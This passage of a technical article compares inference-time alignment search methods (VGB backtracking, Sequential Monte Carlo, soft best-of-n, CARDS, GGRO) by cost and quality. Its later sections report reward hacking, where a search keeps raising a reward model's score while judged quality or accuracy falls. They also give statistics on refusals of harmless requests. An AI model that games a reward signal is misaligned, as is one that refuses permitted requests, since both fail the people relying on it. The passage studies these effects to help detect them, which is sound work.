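Rohatgi and colleagues call this problem error amplification. They study a version of token-by-token guidance that multiplies each token's base probability by the score of the resulting prefix. The method works perfectly with exact scores, but they construct two cases in which mild errors in the scores make it fail.

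In one case, the base model writes a, b or c at random, and a response earns 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. The ideal program would write a and b equally often. But if the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the program picks a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 tokens, it writes about 52 a's instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. Over 10,000 tokens, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and its responses barely overlap with the ideal ones. They all still earn the full reward, so the error only changes how often each response appears.

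The other case does lower the reward. The base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. In the ideal distribution, 73% of tokens are 1s. The scorer is accurate but one token late, so its score for a prefix ignores the newest token. This score is never off by more than a factor of 1.9, but it is always the same for both candidates, so only 50% of the tokens are 1s. The score reflects a bad token one step later, when the program can no longer remove it.

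Widening the beam does not reliably fix a wrong early choice, even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which safe openings always lead to a tiny reward, while risky ones usually lead to none but occasionally to a reward of 1. With 20 binary tokens, the expected reward is about 0.002 for a safe opening and 0.001 for a risky one. A beam of up to 512 prefixes discards every risky opening and gets a reward of 0.002. Sampling responses in proportion to their base probability times their reward gets about 0.33 on average.

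### VGB: a search that can delete text

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which treats the possible prefixes as a tree and walks up as well as down. Its target distribution gives each complete response its base probability times a weight, such as exp(r/β), and the prefix score V estimates the average weight of the completions. At each step, the program chooses between deleting the last token or block and adding a new one:

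- Deleting the last one has weight V(current prefix).
- Adding a particular one has weight p(addition | current prefix) × V(extended prefix).

The algorithm picks a move with probability proportional to these weights. When the prefix is empty, it can only add to it, and when the response is complete, it can only delete from it. The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time.

With the final rewards as the weights in the ibuprofen example, deleting the overrated opening has weight 0.5, and its two endings have weights 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the program goes back 62.5% of the time. For the underrated opening, deleting has weight 0.4 and the endings have weights 0.25 and 0.35, so the program goes back only 40% of the time.

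Errors in the prefix scores don't change the mix of complete responses in the long run. Each link in the tree has a weight equal to the longer prefix's base probability times that prefix's score. The program chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights, regardless of how it got there. Over time, it therefore visits each position in proportion to the total weight of that position's links. A complete response has only one link, whose weight is the response's base probability times its exact final weight, so complete responses appear in the proportions the target requires. In the example, two thirds of them begin with the pharmacist.

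The main guarantee rests on two assumptions: the program knows the exact reward of every complete response, and every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a response of H tokens or blocks, the walk then needs on the order of

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, to bring its complete responses within δ of the target distribution. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the program may have to run it about H times, for a total of about H³ steps. Making the walk linger at complete responses reduces the total to about H².

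The factor (1 + ε)⁴ can be large for an alignment objective. If the weight is exp(r/β), an error equivalent to one reward point multiplies the bound by about 55 when β is 1 and by about 3,000 when β is 0.5. If the reward comes from a learned model, the guarantee also covers only the score that model assigns to the response. For scores that are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that most good responses keep a reasonable chance of appearing, with a bound of about H⁵ steps.

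As a shortcut, their code returns the first complete response it reaches, which biases the result towards the early scores. In the example, 56% of responses would begin with the pharmacist, compared with 44% for guidance without backtracking and 67% in the target.

### What backtracking achieved

The most informative test uses strings of brackets, which are correct if every bracket closes properly. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model mainly on square brackets, then gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets to complete. They drew 3,000 completions with each method.

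| Method | Steps per response | Correct | Different correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-8, 1-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise best-of-32, 8-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

For a user who needs one correct answer, blockwise best-of-8 did better than VGB and took about a third as many steps, but VGB gives more varied answers. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to change direction, cut the number of steps by a factor of five. In a separate test, the momentum version was no closer to the target distribution than token-by-token guidance.

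That test used 12 prefixes that the base model rarely completed correctly. Ordinary VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token guidance did on all 12. But sampling whole responses until one is correct can match the target exactly. VGB took fewer steps than this on 10 of the 12 prefixes, saving at most 56%. The completions were only 17 tokens long, and the saving should be larger when correct responses are rarer.

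When the task was to write stories without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories as more coherent than those of the decoder that couldn't backtrack. That decoder could also get stuck when nearly all of the model's probability was on forbidden tokens, and it took 148,251 steps to generate one 16-token response. In the task of writing tests for a Python function, VGB came closer to the target's mix of test lengths but did about the same on two other measures.

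Backtracking helps only if the score falls soon after a mistake, as it usually did in the bracket task. In the Python task, VGB lost its accuracy advantage when the value function used the base model's internal state at only the last token, instead of the average over all tokens so far.

### Sequential Monte Carlo: keeping alternatives alive

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) never deletes text. It keeps a population of weighted prefixes, called particles, so that a better opening may still be available when the scores change. A basic version repeats three steps:

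1. It extends every prefix by a block sampled from the base model.
2. It multiplies each prefix's weight by its new score divided by its old score.
3. It draws a new population of the same size, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and resets the weights.

Dividing by the old score corrects early mistakes. In the ibuprofen example, suppose 16 prefixes start with eight copies of each opening. The first resampling leaves about nine that say yes and seven that mention the pharmacist. Once the endings are added, the average weight is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the first group and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the second. The next resampling leaves about five and eleven, close to the target's one third and two thirds. If the program had multiplied by the new score alone, the error from the first resampling would have remained.

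*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that a better prefix score makes the weights less variable without changing SMC's target distribution. This matters a great deal when there are few particles. Resampling also loses variety by chance. Even when all 16 weights are equal, only about 10 of the original prefixes survive on average. Many programs therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven.

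Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, relate the computation SMC needs to how far a prefix's score is from the average score of its continuations. If this relative error is on the order of 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially, because errors multiply across steps. An error of 10% per step becomes a factor of 4.6 after 16 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100, while an error of 1/T per step never exceeds a factor of about 2.7 over the whole response. They also prove that guidance with a single prefix and no correction can't get arbitrarily close to the target unless the scores are perfect.

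Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that SMC takes about H sequential rounds, compared with H² for VGB, because it can extend all its prefixes in parallel. Their error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles, so a useful guarantee requires a very large number of them. Suppose a response has 16 blocks, no block more than doubles the true value, and the mismatch between true and estimated targets (their chi-squared divergence) is at most 1. Guaranteeing a total variation error of 0.1 then takes about 100,000 particles, and with 16 particles the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

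SMC can still work well without such a guarantee. Golowich and colleagues compared it with best-of-32 on MATH500, a mathematics test, running each method 100 times per problem. With 32 particles and a process reward model to choose among the finished solutions, SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. Scores that fitted the theory less well often gave higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, which helps when the aim is one correct answer rather than a faithful sample.

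### Revising duplicates with lookahead

*Sampling for Quality* adds a revision step to SMC. It keeps 16 particles and works in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science questions. After each block, the program updates the weights and resamples if they are too uneven. It then tries to improve any duplicated prefix whose reward is low:

1. It samples a replacement for the prefix's last block.
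2. It generates two continuations of the old version and two of the new one, and uses them to estimate the future reward of each.
3. It accepts the replacement with a probability that depends on the two versions' rewards, estimated futures and probabilities under the base model. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to revise samples without changing the target distribution.
4. It repeats the attempt once.

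The revision changes only the last block. To recover from an error several blocks earlier, the program still needs another particle that avoided it.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems.

| Model and test | One sample | Best-of-n | SMC without revision | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
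| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 |

On HumanEval, the full method in *Sampling for Quality* scored 9.1 to 15.3 points higher than a simpler version without lookahead or the revision step. The paper attributes the gains to lookahead, but this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. On 82 of the problems, SMC without revision levelled off at 73% however many particles it used, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

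The comparison with best-of-n is much less fair. The reward for code came from running unit tests, and the paper doesn't specify whether these were the same tests used to grade the final programs. In the experiment on 82 problems, best-of-n picked the most probable program without running any tests. If it had used the tests to choose, best-of-16 would have had a 97% chance of solving a problem that the model solves 20% of the time.

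This evidence comes from code and reasoning problems with definite answers, not from preference objectives such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Lookahead may help code more than most tasks, because half a program usually fails its tests even if the code so far is correct. A reward model can often give a useful score to half a chat reply, and its score for the finished reply is less reliable than a unit test.

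### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n draws a candidate with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With λ = 0.1, the two ibuprofen openings have probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the scorer's error no longer rules out the better one. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice among the candidates, equivalent to sampling once from the base model.

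*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses this rule for complete responses. For a fixed λ, the results converge on π*, the reward-tilted distribution that best trades reward against KL divergence, with λ in place of β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that distribution to the sampler's is at most

(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ)),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Doubling n therefore halves the bound. The expected reward also approaches its limit with a relative error of order 1/n.

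Strong steering needs many more samples. A slightly simpler version of the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 16 samples at λ = 0.5, 134 at λ = 0.25 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. The paper also claims that the 1/n rate for KL divergence can't be improved, but a coin toss is a counterexample. If the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and λ is 0.5, the divergence is 0.0029 for n = 8 and about 0.0006 for n = 16. Doubling n cuts the divergence to about a fifth, while a 1/n rate would only halve it, so the bound can be much higher than the actual divergence.

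Soft selection's most useful property for alignment is that increasing n stops raising the reward once the results are close to the tilted distribution, which limits reward hacking in a way that ordinary best-of-n doesn't. But soft selection can't undo a choice, and when used block by block it sometimes picks a bad candidate that the scorer correctly ranked low. In the bracket test, a program that drew one of eight tokens in proportion to their scores was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% when it took the highest-scoring token. However, drawing in proportion to the scores produced 131 different correct responses, compared with 18 for always taking the highest-scoring token.

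### What recovery costs

The table compares the methods on a 512-token response split into 16 blocks, with 16 candidates per step or 16 particles. The VGB row assumes accurate scores, so the walk goes up and down equally often and takes 16² = 256 moves on average to reach a complete response. The revision row assumes a lookahead of one block and five prefixes that need revising after every block.

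| Method | Tokens generated | Sequential rounds | Full prefixes in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise best-of-16 | 8,192 | 16 | 1 |
| Blockwise soft selection | 8,192 | 16 | 1 |
| SMC | 8,192 | 16 | 16 |
| SMC with revision | About 33,000 | Up to 80 | 16 |
| VGB | About 131,000 | 256 | 1 |

Soft selection adds no computation, so it is worth trying when variety matters or the reward model is easy to exploit. SMC generates and scores as much text as blockwise search but needs more memory. It is the natural method to try next if early scores are unreliable and the mistakes show up in later scores. Revision with lookahead makes sense mainly when a program can check complete text reliably but provides little information about a fragment, as with unit tests. VGB suits responses with few blocks and an exact final check, especially if the developer needs a varied and representative sample, such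 as for training data. The computation it requires is hard to justify for long chat replies.

Before paying for any of these, a developer can measure how much early mistakes cost:

1. For about 100 prompts, save the winner and the runner-up of the first choice.
2. Complete each of them eight times and compare their average final rewards. If the runner-up is rarely much better, there is little to recover.
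3. Where it is better, score both sets of completions after each further block to see when the ranking reverses. A reversal within a block or two favours SMC. If the scores reverse only at the end, it is simpler to choose among complete responses. If a trusted judge prefers the runner-up but the scores never reverse, the developer needs a better scorer.
4. Compare the chosen remedy with several independent runs of blockwise search that use the same total computation, and let the final reward model pick the best result.

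## Counting the cost and judging the result

A comparison at equal cost depends on which cost the developer holds equal. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) bounds the number of tokens that its search samples, but warns that this number doesn't directly measure model runs, waiting time or cache memory. At least five costs matter:

- Tokens generated determine most of the base model's computation.
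- Scorer calls add the computation of a second model, which may be larger than the base model.
- Memory has to hold the cached keys and values of every live candidate.
- Time to first visible text is how long the user waits before reading anything.
- Total time is how long the complete response takes.

### One response, five methods

The table gives these quantities, except memory, for a 256-token response. The times are rough estimates for an otherwise idle GPU, based on an assumed 25 milliseconds to add one token to every live candidate and 100 milliseconds for each round of scoring.

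| Method | Tokens generated | Scorings | Scoring rounds | First text | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 16 | 1 | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Blockwise best-of-16, 32-token blocks | 4,096 | 128 | 8 | 0.9 s | 7.2 s |
| DeAL, 10 candidates, 32-token lookahead | 81,920 (lookahead) | 2,560 | 256 | 0.9 s | 230 s |
| TreeBoN, 16 candidates, four layers | 4,096 | 64 | 4 | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
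| Rejection from 64 candidates, halved every 64 tokens | 7,680 | 120 | 4 | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |

DeAL generates 10 × 32 lookahead tokens for each of the 256 tokens it keeps, or 81,920 in total. The rejection method extends 64, 32, 16 and then 8 candidates by 64 tokens each, for a total of 120 × 64 = 7,680 tokens.

Rejection sampling uses nearly twice as many tokens as best-of-16. It takes almost the same time on an idle GPU but longer on a busy one.

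DeAL shows its first token at the same time as the blockwise search shows its first block, but then adds only about one token per second. Showing text early also has a safety drawback, because a final check on the complete response comes too late to withdraw what the user has already read. A developer who needs that check has to hold the text back, and blockwise search then loses its main speed advantage.

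The estimates also assume that every candidate runs to 256 tokens. Best-of-16 finishes only when its longest response does, while a blockwise search stops as soon as the block it chooses ends the reply. If that happens at token 100, the search takes 3.6 seconds. Running time varies even more from prompt to prompt for methods that resample rejected text, such as CARDS. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* notes that these methods usually limit the number of attempts per segment and then accept the best candidate, which bounds the worst case.

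Scoring can take more time than generation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* timed ARGS, a token-by-token guidance method that runs the reward model on each of the most likely next tokens. Doubling the candidates per token from 10 to 20 raised the average response time from 29.5 seconds to 54.7 but did not raise the reward. The base model runs once per token in both cases, so scoring probably accounted for about 25 of the original 29.5 seconds.

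A token count also doesn't reflect the size of the models. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, so scoring a token takes more than four times as much arithmetic as generating one, yet the paper counts only generated tokens. Qiu and colleagues count arithmetic instead, at about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, and double the total to include a scorer of the same size. Their formula assumes that every token attends to the full 8,192-token context, which overstates the arithmetic for a short reply by about a quarter, equally for TreeBoN and best-of-n.

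### Waiting time on a shared server

Huang, Damani and colleagues combine the costs into one number for each method and prompt:

utility = accuracy − λ_T · tokens − λ_L · seconds.

On mathematics problems, their program mostly chose beam search when both penalties were small, and switched to methods that use less computation as the penalties grew. The developer sets the penalties, so two developers can rank the same methods differently even when they agree on every measurement.

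Their program predicts each method's running time from its average on the training problems. This worked well on a single GPU, but on a shared server, heavy load from other users makes each token slower, and new requests may have to queue. In the example above, if every new batch waits half a second, best-of-16 takes 7.0 seconds, blockwise search takes 11.2 and DeAL takes 358.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses the measured time of one batch of responses to decide whether to draw another. Suppose the best response in the first batch beats 90% of fresh responses from the base model. A second batch of eight would raise that to 93.2% on average. If the developer counts one second of waiting as one percentage point and ignores the compute used, the second batch is worth drawing only if it is expected to take less than 3.2 seconds. The method would probably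 continue after a first batch that took two seconds and stop after one that took five. In simulations, it matched best-of-n's reward with a lower combined penalty for generations and waiting time. Jacobson and colleagues didn't test it on a live server.

### What caching shared prefixes changes

In a blockwise search, all 16 candidates for a block share the same prefix. A program can store the attention keys and values for that prefix once or keep 16 copies. The scorer can also cache its computation for the prefix or reprocess the whole text for every block. The table excludes the prompt.

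| Method | Peak tokens in memory: separate copies | Peak tokens in memory: shared | Tokens the scorer reads: from scratch | Tokens the scorer reads: cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Blockwise best-of-16 | 4,096 | 736 | 18,432 | 4,096 |
| DeAL | 2,880 | 585 | 410,880 | 84,480 |
| TreeBoN | 4,096 | 1,408–1,792 | 10,240 | 4,480–4,864 |
| Rejection from 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 13,312 | 7,680 |

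Sharing prefixes saves the most memory for blockwise search and DeAL, which keep only one prefix. It saves none on the responses in best-of-16 or rejection, which share only the prompt. Rejection can still start four times as many candidates as best-of-16 with the same peak memory, because it drops most of them before the rest get long.

For tree search, *Saffron-1* stores the cache in a trie, which holds each shared prefix only once. The memory saved depends on how much text the surviving candidates share. TreeBoN's 16 final candidates need 1,408 tokens of memory if they all descend from one opening and 1,792 if they descend from four. *ETS* (2025) found that the most accurate search strategy it considered was inefficient because it deliberately keeps a balanced set of branches, which share less text. *ETS* therefore adds a term to the selection rule to favour branches with text in common.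 This saves memory, but developers who use such a rule should check that the search doesn't lose good openings.

Caching also affects the bill. With a 1,000-token prompt and an API that can return 16 continuations per request, best-of-16 sends 1,000 input tokens. Blockwise search sends the prompt and the growing prefix eight times, for a total of 8,896 input tokens, and the developer pays full price for all of them unless the provider discounts repeated text.

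### Why the reward can't be the only measure

A search that maximises a reward model's score will usually raise that score whether or not the responses improve. In the earlier example of six candidate blocks and a noisy scorer, quality still rose, though by less than it would have with a perfect scorer. Quality can fall if the scorer seriously overrates a rare kind of bad response. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that wrongly earns the highest score. Best-of-16 returns such a response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting pattern, in which the true reward rises with n and then collapses.

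*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports a clear case of reward hacking with ARGS on Qwen3-8B. The experiment raised the steering strength from 0.5 to 2.0 on HH-RLHF prompts, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the responses with the base model's own. There was no sign of reward hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward kept rising, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. A developer who chose the strength by reward alone would therefore have made the responses worse. Limiting each token's reward to 2 prevented the hacking, although it lowered the reward model's score.

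Lin and Zhang found a similar pattern without relying on a judge. They used best-of-n on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. As n increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

### Four checks on quality

The most important check is to use a judge, either a person or a language model, that took no part in the search. GPT-4 isn't an independent judge if the search used a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences. The judge should see each pair of responses in both orders, since language models can favour a response because of its position.

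Scoring every response with a held-out reward model, one not used in the search, takes little compute. This check revealed the problem with CARDS on Mistral, where the guiding model's score more than doubled but a second model's barely moved. However, reward models often disagree even without reward hacking. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* used three of them to rank ten Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM disagreed with one Skywork model on 40.3% of pairs and with another on 31.0%, where chance would give 50%. UltraRM and the first Skywork model chose the same best response only 19.7% of the time, where chance would give 10%. A gain on a held-out model is therefore good evidence of improvement, but the lack of one may mean either reward hacking or a difference in what the two models reward.

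Length should be checked separately because reward models and judges can both favour long answers. The judging instructions in *Reward Shaping* and in Lin and Zhang's paper even include "level of detail" as a criterion. A developer should at least report the average length of each method's responses. They can also fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the method and the difference in length, then use it to estimate the win rate for responses of equal length.

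The last check is fluency. *Reward Shaping* measures how often a response repeats phrases and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. In its main experiments, similarity stayed between 0.60 and 0.67 for every method, so it hardly distinguished them. One variant of controlled decoding did repeat itself more, with a diversity score of 0.69 compared with the base model's 0.79. The base model's average log-probability per token is also useful because it is low for oddly worded text like DeAL's "1714-died poet". Repetitive text can have a high log-probability, so neither diversity nor log-probability is enough alone, and neither detects false statements that are fluently written.

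Trusted judgements can also help tune a search. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) sample candidates for a small number of prompts where they can check the true reward. They adjust the weights on the base model's log-probability and on each reward model to maximise that true reward. A reward model's weight can become negative if the model is misleading enough. Prompts used for tuning shouldn't appear in the final test.

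### Beam search, CARDS and whole-response methods compared

Lin and Zhang ran seven kinds of search with the same base model, reward model and prompts. One of them, gradient-guided reward optimisation (GGRO), is their own, so its results deserve more caution than the comparisons among the others. GGRO works on one segment at a time:

1. The base model writes its most likely tokens until its next-token entropy reaches a threshold, which ends the segment.
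2. The program uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which first token would improve the segment's reward most.
3. The base model rewrites the segment from that token. The program makes up to eight versions and keeps the one with the highest reward.

(The published formula for step 2 has its sign reversed and would pick the token that lowers the reward most. The code presumably does the opposite.)

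The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Skywork reward model of the same size. The chunk-level beam search is the six-prefix version described earlier. Rejection sampling drew complete responses until one passed a random test like the one CARDS applies to segments. Lin and Zhang chose the baselines' settings by grid search. The table gives the time for 100 prompts and the peak memory on the harmful prompts. It leaves out SEA, a gradient method that often produced incoherent text.

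| Method | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness, out of 10 | MMLU-Pro correct | Minutes: HH-RLHF | Minutes: MMLU-Pro | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 212 | 1,455 | 29.8 GB |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 1.6% | 8.57 | 53.2% | 100 | 567 | 29.1 GB |
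| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 201 | 1,293 | 44.4 GB |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 8.39 | 51.2% | 327 | 1,860 | 34.6 GB |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 92 | 528 | 29.1 GB |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 252 | 367 | 32.0 GB |

CARDS was nearly as safe as best-of-64 in less than half the time, but it was less helpful and less accurate. Chunk-level beam search's only advantage over best-of-64 was that it used less memory. Rejection sampling, the simplest of the fast methods, did well on everything except the harmful prompts.

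GGRO's lead on those prompts is too large to be sampling noise, since the results varied by only one or two points between random seeds. GGRO also refused more harmless requests, nine in 250 compared with one for best-of-64. That count relied on matching common refusal phrases, so it may have missed refusals worded differently. GGRO has no real lead on helpfulness, with 68 wins and 67 losses in direct comparisons with best-of-64 on 150 prompts.

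Without the gradients, GGRO becomes a blockwise best-of-n with variable segments. That version gave unsafe replies to 38.0% of the harmful prompts, so the safety gain seems to come from the gradients rather than from the choice among segments.

Which methods are faster depends on the task. GGRO was slower than best-of-64 on short replies, but took less than a third as long as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, where a higher entropy threshold made it intervene less often. Speed also depends on the software. With replies of at most 150 tokens, best-of-64 generated no more than 80 tokens per second and beam search no more than 28, which suggests that the beam search code made poor use of the GPU's parallelism. The two models' weights take up about 29 GB of memory, and most of the additional 15 GB that best-of-64 used came from processing 16 responses at once. Smaller batches would have needed less memory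 but more time.

Lin and Zhang's conditions were therefore common but not equal in cost, and the methods also generated different amounts of text.

### A fair test at equal cost

A developer choosing between methods can run the comparison as follows:

1. Choose the cost that matters most for the product, such as total time under normal server load or GPU time per response. Set limits for the others.
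2. Include the base model with a good prompt, ordinary best-of-n, and any fine-tuned model that could answer directly. Use the same final selector for every search.
3. Run everything on the same inference engine, with prefix caching switched on. Include all scorer calls and final selection in the cost, and record the slowest 5% of responses as well as the average.
4. Tune every method on the same validation prompts, with the same number of trials. Then adjust the number of candidates until the methods cost the same, at three budgets such as 4, 16 and 64 times the cost of one response.
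5. Test on new prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. About 800 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.
6. Have the independent judge compare the methods directly with each other, as well as with the base model. Ask people to judge about 100 of the same pairs, to see how often they agree with it.
7. Report the guiding reward, the held-out reward, the length-adjusted win rate and the fluency measures at each budget. If the guiding reward keeps rising while the judge's win rate falls, use the smaller budget or replace the scorer.
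8. Resample the prompts with replacement to get a confidence interval for each difference. If two methods are too close to separate, choose the simpler one.
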